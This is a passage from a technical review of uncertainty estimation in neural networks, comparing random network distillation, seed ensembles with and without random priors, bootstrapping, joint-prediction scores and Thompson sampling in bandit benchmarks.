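Ciosek and colleagues scored the ensembles by the probability that the averaged prediction assigned to the most likely class. Like Pearce and colleagues, they did not use disagreement between ensemble members.

Disagreement between ensemble members can help detect unfamiliar images when average confidence does not. Suppose all ten members give a blurred but familiar dog a probability of 0.55 for "dog". A detector based on confidence would flag the image, even though the members agree completely. If instead half the members give an unfamiliar image 0.95 for "dog" and half give it 0.95 for "frog", the average confidence is only slightly lower, at about 0.5, but the disagreement is very large. A detector based on disagreement would therefore separate the two images much more clearly than one based on confidence.

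The 2020 comparison did not measure ensemble disagreement, so it can't show whether copying error is better. Disagreement would not necessarily have done better on CIFAR-10, since earlier work on large image networks found that disagreement between seeds was not a useful sign of unfamiliarity.

A single network has no others to differ from, so its disagreement is zero on every image and its AUROC would be 0.5. The scores of 0.82 and 0.88 measure how well an ordinary classifier's confidence detects unfamiliar images. The largest gap in the table is therefore between copying error and classifier confidence.

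Counting only the copying networks also slightly understates the training that copying error requires, because the system still needs a classifier for its actual task. With one copying network it trains two networks, and with ten it trains eleven. An ensemble of ten trains only ten, since the same networks supply both the predictions and the uncertainty.

### Why copying error can equal ensemble variance

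Researchers used copying error for years without knowing exactly what kind of uncertainty it measured. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, February 2026) proved that for infinitely wide networks, copying error measures the same uncertainty as a seed ensemble. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zanger, 2026) describes this result as a missing theoretical foundation for a widely used method.

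The proof uses the formula for very wide networks given earlier. A network that starts as the function s and trains on targets y becomes

f(x) = G(x)y + [s(x) − G(x)s(X)]

where G(x) determines how corrections at the training inputs X carry over to x, and the bracket contains all of a seed ensemble's disagreement.

A copying network starts as some function u₀, and its targets are the random network's outputs g(X). After training, it becomes

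u(x) = G(x)g(X) + [u₀(x) − G(x)u₀(X)]

Subtracting g(x) and rearranging gives the copying error before squaring:

u(x) − g(x) = [u₀(x) − g(x)] − G(x)[u₀(X) − g(X)]

This is the bracketed expression for the ensemble, with u₀ − g in place of s. Since u₀ and g are independent draws from the same distribution, their difference has twice the variance of either. The expected squared copying error is therefore exactly twice the variance of the seed ensemble.

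In the earlier example with one training input and a correlation of 0.5, the ensemble variance at the new input was 0.75 when half of each correction carried over. The squared copying error at that input averages 1.5.

Zanger and colleagues leave out the factor of one half when they first state the result, but include it in the proof and in a later theorem. The factor doesn't affect AUROC, because halving all the scores doesn't change their order. It would matter to anyone who used the copying error as a variance in a regression model.

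The labels appear in the ensemble's formula only in the term G(x)y, outside the bracket, so they don't affect how much its members disagree. Copying error therefore has no advantage in this setting from ignoring the labels.

### How many ensemble members one copy replaces

A copying network usually has many outputs that share the same hidden layers. Zanger and colleagues show that at infinite width, these outputs behave as if they came from separate networks. Half the mean squared error over K outputs then has the same probability distribution as the variance of a seed ensemble with K + 1 members. The ensemble needs one extra member because its average must be estimated from the members themselves, whereas the copying error has a known average of zero.

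This gives copying error a practical advantage over a small ensemble, because more outputs make the estimate less noisy. The typical relative error of the estimated variance is √(2/K), which gives these values:

| Seed ensemble | Equivalent number of copying outputs | Typical error of the estimated variance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 members | 2 | 100% |
| 5 members | 4 | 71% |
| 10 members | 9 | 47% |
| 15 members | 14 | 38% |
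| 257 members | 256 | 9% |

If the true variances are close, an ensemble of ten can thus easily give a familiar input a higher variance than an unfamiliar one by chance. A copying network with 256 outputs would do this far less often. Adding outputs to one network also takes far less compute than training hundreds of networks.

### Assumptions and experiments

Besides width, the result requires that the copying network, the random network and the ensemble members have the same design and draw their starting weights from the same distribution. Training must use squared error on a fixed data set, take infinitesimally small steps using all the data at once, and continue until the fit is exact.

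Under these conditions, networks change so little internally that they behave like linear models with fixed features. Ordinary networks learn new features during training. A network trained to tell dogs from frogs may discard details that don't help with that task, whereas a network trained to copy random numbers may have to keep them. The two could then respond differently to an unfamiliar image, and the theorem doesn't determine which would detect it better.

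Zanger and colleagues tested the result on a small synthetic regression problem with three inputs, ten training points and 5,000 test points. They compared the variance of 512 separate networks with the error of one copying network with 512 outputs. As the networks became wider, the average gap between the variance and the error fell sharply, including at widths that people use in practice. The two also became more strongly correlated across test points.

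This experiment supports the mathematics but provides little evidence about photographs. It used ten points in three dimensions, which are easy to fit exactly, and both methods used squared error. It did not include image classifiers, the random mini-batches used in ordinary training, or a copying network that failed to converge.

The equivalence is with a seed ensemble, not a Bayesian posterior. To get the posterior, Zanger and colleagues replace the random network with the matched random function that He and colleagues had used for ensembles. Each output's error is then an independent draw from the posterior with its mean subtracted. Adding that error to a separate estimate of the mean gives one function sampled from the posterior, which an agent could use for Thompson sampling. This result, too, is exact only at infinite width.

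### What explains the 2020 gap?

If the theorem's conditions had held in the CIFAR-10 test, copying error and the disagreement of a very large seed ensemble would have ranked the images in the same order, so the random targets would have given no advantage. The gap must therefore come from the experiment not meeting those conditions, or from the score that Ciosek and colleagues used for the ensembles.

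Several differences could explain the 2020 results. The ensembles measured uncertainty by confidence instead of disagreement between members, and ten members trained from different seeds give only a noisy estimate of disagreement. Classifiers also usually train with a different loss from networks that copy random ones. Finally, networks of ordinary size learn different features from labels than from random targets. This could be an advantage of random targets, but the 2020 results don't isolate its effect.

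A later comparison reduces one of these differences, the small size of the ensemble. Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, trained classifiers on one of four sets of small greyscale images: MNIST digits, Fashion MNIST, NotMNIST letters or KMNIST handwritten Japanese characters. The unfamiliar images came from the other three sets and from a distorted version of the training set. The table gives the average AUROC over all combinations, with standard deviations across ten runs.

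| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Seed ensemble, 3 members | 0.923 ± 0.001 |
| Seed ensemble, 15 members | 0.940 ± 0.001 |
| Copying error, 256 outputs | 0.944 ± 0.004 |
| Contextual similarity distillation | 0.966 ± 0.004 |

The ensemble's score approached that of copying error as members were added, and with 15 members the difference was 0.004. On a related score that treats familiar images as the class to detect, the ensemble of 15 was slightly ahead, at 0.947 against 0.942. The equivalence would predict this pattern if most of the small ensemble's disadvantage came from having few members. The comparison doesn't test the equivalence directly, because the copying network was smaller than the classifiers and had a different design from its random target.

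The results may also be somewhat optimistic for every method, because the researchers chose the training settings by AUROC with Fashion MNIST as the familiar set and the other sets as unfamiliar data. The settings therefore depended partly on the same kinds of unfamiliar images used in the final test.

Contextual similarity distillation, which has no random target to copy, got the best score in the table. It uses a formula for the variance of an infinite ensemble with matched random functions. The variance at x is the similarity of x to itself, as measured by the neural tangent kernel, minus a term for what the training data determine. A network can learn that term by training on the similarities between x and the training inputs. In the example with one training input, the variance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

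In practice, one network learns these similarities for many inputs at once, so the method is approximate. Adding altered copies of the images to the training data raised the method's AUROC to 0.982. On these images, its score, which is derived from ensemble variance, detected unfamiliar inputs better than copying error did.

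## Classification scored on joint predictions

AUROC measures whether an ensemble's members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, but not whether they disagree by the right amount. Scoring joint predictions tests the amount, because an ensemble whose members disagree too little or too much gives the wrong probabilities to combinations of outcomes. In 2021 and 2022, DeepMind researchers used joint predictions to compare seed ensembles with ensembles that had additive priors.

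### Scoring ten labels at once

Their score is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true label probabilities to the ensemble's joint prediction:

score = average of ln [P(y₁, …, y₁₀) / P̂(y₁, …, y₁₀)]

P is the true probability of the ten labels, and P̂ is the ensemble's probability for them. Lower scores are better. Nobody knows P for photographs, so the researchers used the joint negative log-likelihood for those. The two scores differ by the same amount for every ensemble, so they rank the ensembles in the same order.

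Ten inputs chosen at random can fail to show which of two models makes better joint predictions. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bag of coins, each with its own probability of heads, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One forecaster treats every toss as an independent 50/50 event. A better forecaster knows that if a coin lands heads once, it has a two-thirds chance of landing heads again. If the bag holds 1,000 coins, ten random draws include the same coin twice only about 4% of the time. Otherwise, the two forecasters make identical predictions.

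Tossing a single coin ten times would reveal the difference, but it would also give a perfect score to a forecaster who wrongly believes that every coin in the bag has the same bias. Osband and colleagues therefore use dyadic sampling, in which they draw two random inputs, the equivalent of two coins, and fill each of the ten places with one of the two at random. In logistic regression with five or more input dimensions, ten inputs sampled this way were enough for an ideal predictor to halve the loss of one that always answered 50/50, whereas even 10,000 independent inputs were too few.

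To see how repetition affects the score, suppose all ten inputs are the same. Two ensembles, each with two members, both give label 1 a marginal probability of 0.5. In the first ensemble, both members predict 0.5. In the second, one member predicts 0.9 and the other predicts 0.1. The table shows the joint negative log-likelihood of each ensemble for two possible sets of labels.

| Labels at the repeated input | Members predict 0.5 and 0.5 | Members predict 0.9 and 0.1 |
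|---|---|---|
| Label 1 all ten times | 6.93 | 1.75 |
| Each label five times | 6.93 | 12.04 |

Disagreement improves the score if the label is fixed but unknown, and worsens it if the label is random.

### The Neural Testbed

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) reported the first large comparison. The testbed is a set of artificial problems with two classes and two input variables. In each problem, a random network with two hidden layers of 50 units sets the true class probabilities. There are three noise levels and seven training set sizes, from 1 example to 1,000. Instead of dyadic sampling, this version used ten independent test inputs, which work well enough in two dimensions.

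| Method | Accuracy | Marginal score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.793 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Seed ensemble | 0.792 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.793 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with additive priors | 0.790 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.796 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Langevin sampling approximates Bayesian inference closely but needs far more computation. Additive priors cut the seed ensemble's joint score by 25%, about four-fifths of the reduction achieved by Langevin sampling. On geometric average, the ensemble with priors gave the ten true labels 1.4 times as much probability as the seed ensemble did.

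Disagreement among the seed ensemble's members did not improve its joint predictions. Multiplying its ten marginal predictions together, as though the labels were independent, would give an expected joint score of 1.28 (ten times 0.128), slightly better than its actual joint score. Plots of one problem may explain this. The members of the seed ensemble had very similar boundaries between the two classes, while the boundaries of members with priors varied widely.

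The hypermodel, a network that generates the weights of other networks, was the only other method in the comparison that clearly beat the single network on joint predictions. It scored 1.107, and it too had an additive prior.

The test favoured additive priors because Osband and colleagues drew the prior functions from the same distribution as the networks that generated the data. An engineer working on a real problem wouldn't know that distribution. Osband and colleagues checked whether the results depended on the generating network by trying seven activation functions and five widths for it, while keeping the tuned methods unchanged. The methods' joint scores correlated strongly across these versions, but every version still generated the data with random fully connected networks.

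Some of the advantage of the ensemble with priors could come from bootstrapping, because its tuning also included trying different forms of bootstrapping and keeping the best setting.

### Separating priors from bootstrapping

Dwaracherla and colleagues separated the two in 2022 by comparing three kinds of ensemble:

- Seeds only: the networks differ in their starting weights.
- Seeds with priors: each network also has its own additive prior.
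- Priors with bootstrapping: each network also has its own random weights for the training examples.

They did not test bootstrapping without priors, so the experiments can't show whether bootstrapping alone would have been enough.

Each ensemble had 100 networks. The researchers used a larger version of the testbed, with 2, 10 or 100 input dimensions, 1 to 1,000 training examples per dimension (2 to 100,000 in total), and again three noise levels. They averaged the results over ten random problems for each combination of settings and used dyadic sampling for the joint score.

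On the problems with 100 input values, none of the ensembles differed significantly from a single network in marginal predictions. In joint predictions, the seed ensemble was somewhat better than a single network, and adding priors improved the score significantly. Dwaracherla and colleagues give these results as charts without printed values, so the two-dimensional testbed's table is a better guide to the size of the effect. They report that with few examples and little noise, the seed ensemble scored close to a 50/50 guess on joint predictions.

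Bootstrapping made little difference when each method was tuned separately for each problem. With one setting for the whole testbed, the ensemble with both priors and bootstrapping did best.

A likely explanation is that without noise added to the targets, the prior must be wider to compensate, as in the two-weight model, and how much wider depends on the amount of data. In linear regression with T training examples, evenly informative inputs, and a true prior variance and noise variance of 1, the ensemble's prior needs a variance of about 1 + T. This is 11 for ten examples and 1,001 for a thousand, so no single setting works for both. With bootstrapping, the correct prior variance is 1 in both cases.

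The benefit of priors also depends on the amount of training data. With two-dimensional inputs, priors clearly improved joint predictions only when there were about 30 training examples or fewer. Osband and colleagues found that this limit rises with the input dimension, so priors may still help with 100-dimensional inputs at training set sizes where they no longer clearly help with two-dimensional ones.

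### Photographs and other real data

The CIFAR-10 experiments are a more realistic test, because nobody could draw the prior from the process that produced the photographs. Dwaracherla and colleagues used a convolutional network with 11 blocks of layers for each ensemble member. The prior was a much smaller random convolutional network, whose output they added to the class scores before the softmax. They trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or all 50,000 images and always tested on the full test set.

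With 100 members, the ensembles with and without priors made similar marginal predictions, somewhat better than a single network's. The ensemble with priors made much better joint predictions than the one without, and the gain was larger with smaller training sets.

The gain was also larger with 100 members than with ten. A calculation suggests why diverse ensembles need many members. Suppose there is too little data to identify two photographs, and each member confidently picks a random class for each photograph. The chance that at least one member gets both right is about 10% with ten members and 63% with 100. If none does, the ensemble gives the correct pair of labels almost no probability. Extra members would help much less if they all made nearly the same guesses. The comparison between sizes is not exact, because the prior scale was fixed at 30 in the larger ensemble and tuned separately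 for each training set size in the smaller one.

Bootstrapping did not improve on well-tuned priors in ensembles of ten, whether each member kept on average 50%, 75% or 90% of the examples. The 50% version did worse than the others, even on marginal predictions. CIFAR-10 labels contain little noise, so there was little for bootstrapping to capture.

In *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, Osband and colleagues compared seven methods on ten real data sets, including wine quality, credit records, handwritten characters and CIFAR-10. They tuned each method for each data set and training set size. The methods again did not differ significantly on marginal predictions, but they differed widely on joint predictions. Their joint scores on the testbed and on the real data had a correlation of 0.94 (uncertainty range 0.86 to 0.99). The pattern also held for full training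 sets alone.

This correlation supports using the testbed to compare methods, but it reflects differences among all seven methods, not just the effect of adding priors. The classifiers were small, with only two hidden layers even for photographs. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, a 2023 paper by other researchers, describes the testbed's tasks as "small-scale and artificial" and treats the testbed as a sanity check.

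### When noise is uneven

Bootstrapping helped more when some labels were noisier than others. Dwaracherla and colleagues took testbed problems with medium noise and changed 25% of the training labels in one class to the other class. Across 100 random seeds, ensembles with priors made better joint predictions than plain ensembles, and bootstrapping improved them further. Marginal predictions hardly differed. In a breakdown for ten input values, bootstrapping helped most with medium-sized training sets. With very little data, the prior determines most of the prediction, and with a lot of data, little uncertainty remains.

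Resampling the training data can make ensemble members disagree more where labels are noisier, without needing to know where that is. If four similar training images are all labeled "cat", leaving out two at random does not change the prediction. If two are labeled "cat" and two "dog", one member may keep the two "cat" images and another the two "dog" images, so their predictions may differ. An additive prior does not depend on the labels, so it does not add this disagreement where labels conflict.

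On CIFAR-10, Dwaracherla and colleagues corrupted 25% of the training labels in five of the ten classes, replacing each with a random label from the other five. They used all 50,000 images and ten members per ensemble. Adding priors barely improved the seed ensemble. Bootstrapping with 75% or 90% of the examples clearly improved joint predictions, and bootstrapping with 90% also improved marginal predictions.

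Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that random convolutional priors don't work well with corrupted labels. But the size of the training set may also explain the result, since priors helped less with more data even when the labels were clean. Repeating the test with 100 or 1,000 images would help separate the two explanations.

Dwaracherla and colleagues report corrupting only the training labels, which made them wrong in a systematic way that did not occur in the test data. Some of the benefit of bootstrapping may therefore come from ensemble members being less influenced by wrong labels, rather than from better estimates of ordinary noise.

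### The theorem on uneven noise

The lower bound that Dwaracherla and colleagues derived for ensembles with priors but no bootstrapping also covers noise that varies between inputs. For linear regression with known noise levels and a very large ensemble whose average is correct, the bound is:

expected divergence from the posterior ≥ ½ Σᵢ ln [(1 + Tγ̄) / (1 + Tγᵢ)]

T is the number of training examples. For each direction i in weight space, γᵢ is the expected signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance in the outcome due to uncertainty about the weight, divided by the noise variance. γ̄ is the average of the γᵢ. The ratios can differ because noise varies between inputs, or because the inputs vary more in some directions than in others.

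In the two-weight model, nine observations with a noise variance of 1 all concerned the first weight. That gives γ₁ = 1, γ₂ = 0 and γ̄ = 0.5, so the bound is

½ [ln (5.5/10) + ln (5.5/1)] = 0.55

This is the divergence that remains with the best single prior variance, 5.5.

More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the two ratios are 1 and 1/9, the bound rises towards 0.51 as the number of examples grows. The posterior narrows in both directions, but the ensemble's relative spread is still wrong.

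Bootstrapping can remove the error entirely in this setting, but it has to add noise to each target with the true variance at that input and give noisier examples less weight in training. This requires knowing how noisy the targets are at every input. The random example weights in the classification experiments were chosen without this knowledge, so the theorem does not guarantee that they produce the right amount of disagreement.

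### Why earlier work found no benefit from bootstrapping

Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) found in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* that bootstrapped ensembles of deep networks were no better than simpler baselines. They still found no benefit after adjusting for the smaller number of distinct examples in each resample, so they questioned whether randomising the data is a useful source of uncertainty in deep learning.

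Dwaracherla and colleagues reply that these experiments used small ensembles and data with little noise, and scored only marginal predictions. Under such conditions, their own results mostly agree with those of Nixon and colleagues. Bootstrapping did not help an ensemble of ten members trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels. In another test, they gave 1% of the images random labels and varied the ensemble size. Bootstrapping hurt the marginal predictions of small ensembles but improved those of larger ones, and it clearly improved joint predictions.

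This last test used the same prior scale for every training set size, so bootstrapping may have partly made up for a prior that was not tuned to the amount of data, as on the testbed. The evidence for bootstrapping is therefore strongest when noise is uneven or careful tuning is impractical, and weak for clean image data.

Bootstrapping can also leave the original ensemble intact. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) divides each member's error into a part from its own training run and a part from noise in the targets. Members trained on the same data share the second part, so their disagreement does not include it. The method trains an ordinary seed ensemble to make the final prediction, then repeats a small part of each member's training on new data to estimate the missing uncertainty. This avoids the loss of accuracy from training on resamples,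 but the method is for regression, not classification.

### Epinets on ImageNet

The largest joint-prediction tests used epinets, the small add-on networks that contain a fixed random prior. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues attached epinets to image networks trained on ImageNet and kept the image networks' weights fixed. Each epinet takes features from its image network and a list of 30 random numbers. Changing the list changes the prediction, as switching to another member of an ensemble does.

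An epinet made much better joint predictions than a seed ensemble of 100 networks, though it had fewer weights in total than two of those networks. Its marginal predictions were no better than those of the image network alone. The same pattern held on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes.

These results show that a model with a random prior can make good joint predictions on large images with little computation. They do not isolate the prior's effect, because the ImageNet comparison included no ensemble with additive priors. The epinet also averaged 1,000 random predictions, compared with the ensemble's 100, and its joint score was still improving beyond 1,000, so some of its advantage may come from averaging more predictions.

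The joint score also has two weaknesses on photographs. First, dyadic sampling repeats exact copies of an image, which a model could exploit. Osband and colleagues checked for this by randomly cropping and flipping each copy, and found similar results. Second, the repeated images always have the same label, so confident predictions can improve the joint score a lot. Sharpening the epinet's predictions after training improved its joint score more than its marginal score. A better joint score on photographs can therefore partly reflect a better confidence level, not only a better representation of what the model does not know.

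### What joint scores imply about unfamiliar inputs

The test inputs in the testbed and CIFAR-10 comparisons came from the same distribution as the training inputs, so the scores are direct evidence about uncertainty on familiar kinds of input but only indirect evidence about uncertainty on unfamiliar ones.

The indirect evidence is strongest for very small training sets. Ten random CIFAR-10 images leave out three or four of the ten classes on average, so a model trained on them has to classify many images from classes missing from its training data. Priors helped most when, as here, the training data were consistent with many answers, and they are meant to help in the same way on inputs far from the training data.

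A picture of a house number has no correct label among CIFAR-10's ten classes, unlike a test photograph from a missing class. A random function that varies usefully between photographs of animals and vehicles may vary much less between house numbers, or the trained network may cancel it there. The joint score also does not compare disagreement on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so an ensemble could improve its score without becoming better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Dwaracherla and colleagues could have tested this by measuring the AUROC of their CIFAR-10 ensembles' disagreement on house numbers, but did not.

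More disagreement may not help detection. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) concluded that an ensemble's diversity, however measured, does not meaningfully improve its detection of out-of-distribution data. The earlier work on large image networks reached a similar conclusion. Neither finding covers additive priors.

Some tasks need joint predictions on unfamiliar inputs. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) considers a medical model that researchers can at first test only on patients doctors chose to screen. To estimate its error on everyone else, the researchers have to decide which other patients to examine. The uncertainty of the average error depends on how the unknown outcomes are related. If 100 patients' errors are independent, they largely average out, but not if they all depend on the same unknown fact about an unscreened group. In that case, examining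 a few patients from the group could remove much of the uncertainty.

In the paper's main experiments, which compare ways of choosing whom to label, planning just one step ahead beat standard methods. This is evidence for planning but doesn't favor any particular kind of ensemble. The paper also reports that uncertainty estimates often become less reliable as the model is updated with new labels. The testbed and CIFAR-10 comparisons could not show this, because each ensemble was trained on a fixed data set and scored once.

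## Bandit comparisons

In a contextual bandit problem, an algorithm receives some information (the context), chooses one of several actions, and observes the reward for that action alone. For example, a website that shows each visitor one joke receives a rating for that joke but not for the others.

The comparisons so far used fixed training sets, whereas a bandit algorithm collects its own data. When ensemble members disagree too little, they may all wrongly predict a low reward for an untried action. The algorithm then earns less reward because it never chooses that action and so never gets the data that would correct the error.

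### One round of Thompson sampling

Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, turned a mushroom data set into a bandit problem. Eating a safe mushroom gives a reward of 5. Eating a poisonous one gives 5 half the time and −35 the other half, for an average of −15. Leaving the mushroom gives 0, so eating is worthwhile only if the chance of poison is below 25%.

Suppose an ensemble of four members predicts rewards of 3, −6, −9 and 1 for eating the next mushroom. One round of Thompson sampling then works as follows:

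1. Draw one member at random, say the last.
2. Take the action with the highest reward according to that member. It predicts 1 for eating and 0 for leaving, so the algorithm eats the mushroom.
3. Observe the reward, say 5.
4. Add the mushroom, the action and the reward to the training data, and train all four members on it.

Two of the four members predict a higher reward for eating this mushroom than for leaving it, so the algorithm eats it with probability one half. If all four members had predicted the average, −2.75, the algorithm would have left the mushroom and learned nothing about that kind of mushroom. But if the members still disagreed after a thousand similar mushrooms, the algorithm would keep eating poisonous ones.

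*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) gives a more extreme example. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, and 999 of them are known to give a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The last action always gives the same reward, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every action therefore has an expected reward of 0.5. If half the ensemble members predict 1 for the last action and half predict 0, Thompson sampling takes two rounds on average to try it, and the expected total regret is 0.5. If all members predict 0.5 for every action and the algorithm breaks ties at random, the expected total regret over a long run is about 250.

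### The Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown

Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek compared 52 versions of more than a dozen algorithms on eight real data sets. The algorithms included Bayesian linear regression, Gaussian processes, dropout, variational inference, networks with noise added to their weights, and bootstrapped networks. Most of the neural networks had two hidden layers of 100 units.

Besides the mushrooms, the problems involved diagnosing a space shuttle's radiator system (Statlog), identifying forest types (Covertype), choosing share portfolios (Financial), recommending jokes (Jester), guessing people's occupations (Adult and Census) and estimating when songs were released (Song). In most problems, each action was a guess at the correct class. The problems ran for 3,713 to 250,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated each one 50 times.

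The scores are regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing actions at random. A score of 0 is perfect, and 100 is no better than random choice. On most of these data sets, regret is measured against the best reward available in each round, so even a very good algorithm can have a high score if the context doesn't determine the best action.

The default bootstrapped method gave every example to each of its ten networks, so in practice it was a seed ensemble. The table compares it with three other methods. The first, the greedy network, is a single network that always takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The second applies Bayesian linear regression to features that a network computes from the context. The third applies it to the original context and had the best average rank of all.

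| Data set | Seed ensemble | Greedy network | Linear regression on network features | Linear regression on the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 5.60 | 6.68 | 2.22 | 2.37 |
| Statlog | 0.65 | 2.85 | 0.91 | 7.34 |
| Covertype | 26.23 | 27.74 | 29.91 | 34.00 |
| Financial | 9.21 | 12.73 | 11.44 | 5.66 |
| Jester | 73.38 | 69.93 | 75.43 | 61.87 |
| Adult | 82.66 | 83.09 | 87.31 | 76.80 |
| Song | 90.60 | 91.55 | 95.18 | 86.14 |
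| Census | 38.86 | 38.58 | 55.34 | 32.56 |
| Average rank | 22.4 | 28.7 | 22.0 | 13.9 |

The seed ensemble came joint 18th of the 52 versions by average rank. It clearly beat the greedy network on Statlog, Covertype and Financial, but clearly lost to it on Jester. On Statlog, one action is correct about 80% of the time, and a single network can get stuck choosing it. The ensemble took about ten times as long to run as the greedy network.

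Two other versions of the bootstrapped method, with settings tuned on Mushroom and Statlog, used two and three networks instead of ten. Their average ranks were 22.6 and 22.9, almost the same as the ten-network version's. This suggests that the ensemble's rank did not depend much on a precise estimate of uncertainty.

Several of these problems need little exploration. Riquelme and colleagues ran the same linear model with Thompson sampling and with greedy action selection. On Financial, the greedy version scored 2.18 and Thompson sampling 7.26 (lower is better), because the problem was too short for exploration to help. On Jester, the two were almost equal. The algorithms also began by trying every action three times, so there was some data on every action before they started choosing.

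"Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown" appeared shortly before "Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning", and none of the ensembles it tested had a random prior. Its results therefore show how ensembles perform without priors, but not whether priors improve them.

### The wheel bandit

Riquelme and colleagues also designed an artificial problem, the wheel bandit, in which exploration matters much more. Each context is a random point in a circle of radius 1. One safe action always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four give about 1, except that when the point is in an outer ring, one of them gives about 50. Which one depends on the quarter of the circle the point is in.

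The problem gets harder as the ring gets thinner. The last column of the table, calculated from the rewards alone, gives the score of an algorithm that always chooses the safe action. That score is above 100 because random choice finds the large reward in a fifth of the rounds that fall in the ring.

| Share of contexts in the ring | Seed ensemble | Greedy network | Linear regression on network features | Always the safe action |
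|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5.87 | 25.10 | 1.10 | 124 |
| 51% | 28.47 | 44.89 | 1.77 | 124 |
| 19% | 90.62 | 89.85 | 4.32 | 122 |
| 10% | 102.59 | 104.72 | 11.42 | 120 |
| 2% | 101.76 | 104.23 | 52.64 | 104 |

The seed ensemble did well with a wide ring but was no better than random choice with a thin one. The three initial tries of each action partly explain this. With the widest ring, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them finds the large reward. With the thinnest ring, the chance is about 6%, so the algorithm usually has to explore without having seen a large reward. Riquelme and colleagues suggest that the networks mostly agreed, so the algorithm got stuck on the safe action.

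Random priors are meant to prevent this kind of failure, but it is unclear whether they would here. The thinnest ring is 0.01 wide and lies right next to contexts where the risky actions earn a reward of about 1. A smooth random function would hardly change over that distance, so a network trained to cancel it inside the circle would probably cancel it in the ring too. The shape of the prior might matter as much as its size, as with the gaps in tabular data.

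A method can have low regret even when its uncertainty estimates are inaccurate. In another experiment, Riquelme and colleagues used linear models with 20 actions to compare the exact posterior with two approximations that ignore correlations between weights. The approximation that understates each weight's variance had lower regret than the exact posterior. The other keeps each variance correct but explored far too much with 30 input features. An ensemble whose members disagree too little can therefore have low regret on problems that need little exploration.

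### A linear bandit with uneven noise

In 2022, Dwaracherla and colleagues tested priors directly, using the same three kinds of ensemble as in their classification experiments. Each problem had four actions, which stayed the same in every round. Two random numbers described each action, and its average reward was a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. The noise in the reward also depended on these numbers, so some actions had noisier rewards than others.

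Dwaracherla and colleagues treated the ensembles as infinitely large. In each round, the algorithm drew a new member from the exact distribution of such an ensemble's members. They tuned the ensembles without bootstrapping for the lowest final regret. For the ensemble with both priors and bootstrapping, they used the settings that reproduce the exact posterior, so its results are those of exact Thompson sampling.

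Dwaracherla and colleagues compared three ensembles. The one whose members differed only in their random seeds did far worse than the other two. Adding prior functions helped a lot, and adding bootstrapping as well gave the lowest regret. The paper shows these results only as curves, without printed values.

The seed ensemble was almost certain to do poorly, because its members are all identical in a linear model whose loss has a single minimum. Drawing one at random is then the same as using a single greedy model.

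Suppose one action depends only on the first weight and gives an average reward of 0.5, and another depends only on the second weight and gives an average reward of 2. If the algorithm has tried only the first action, every ensemble member predicts about 0.5 for it. Weight decay has pulled the second weight to zero, so every member predicts 0 for the second action. The algorithm therefore never tries the second action and gets 1.5 less reward per round than it could. It would try the second action only if the first one's estimated reward fell below zero. With a random prior of standard deviation 1, about 31% of members predict more than 0.5 for the second action, so the algorithm tries it after about three rounds on average.

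The gap between the other two ensembles was also predictable. Without bootstrapping, the right prior variance grows with the number of observations, so no fixed prior suits a whole run. In the earlier linear regression example, a prior that is right after a thousand rounds would have a standard deviation about 32 times too large at the start, while a prior that is right at the start would leave too little disagreement between ensemble members later.

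Bandits also tend to produce uneven data, because a successful algorithm chooses good actions more often. It learns more about some directions in weight space than others, so no single prior variance can be right for all of them, even if every action is equally noisy. When Dwaracherla and colleagues gave noisier observations less weight in training, the ensemble with priors improved somewhat, but the one with bootstrapping still performed better.

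This experiment confirms that errors in the linear theory lead to higher regret. It provides little evidence about ensembles of deep networks, whose members can differ even if only their random seeds are different.

### Neural bandits with and without priors

In a neural bandit, a random neural network generates the rewards, so the ensemble members must also be neural networks. *Hypermodels for Exploration* (Dwaracherla, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compared ensembles with and without additive priors on a neural bandit.

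Each action was described by 20 numbers. The reward came from a network with two hidden layers of three units each, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each ensemble member had a trainable network with two hidden layers of ten units each. The main experiments used ensembles of 10, 30, 100 and 300 members.

Ensembles with priors had significantly lower regret than plain ensembles across different numbers of actions and ensemble sizes. The paper reports the regret only as curves. It attributes the result to the small weights that networks normally start with, which make every member's initial predictions close to zero, so the members of a plain ensemble hardly disagree about untried actions.

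This is better evidence for priors than the linear test, because nothing forces the members of a seed ensemble to be identical. But like the Neural Testbed, the test favoured priors, because the prior networks had the same design as the network that generated the rewards, with weights scaled to match. The ensembles without priors also used only standard starting weights. Larger starting weights might have produced more disagreement, although Dwaracherla, Lu and colleagues argue that they would make training too slow.

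Adding noise to the targets increased regret here, both for the ensembles with priors and for a linear hypermodel, an alternative that needs less computation and generates its members' weights from random numbers. In a separate test of the hypermodel, added noise helped only when the rewards were noisier, with a standard deviation of 2. The researchers suggest that gradient descent on small random batches may already supply enough noise in the easier cases. The benefit of bootstrapping in the linear test therefore may not extend to neural networks.

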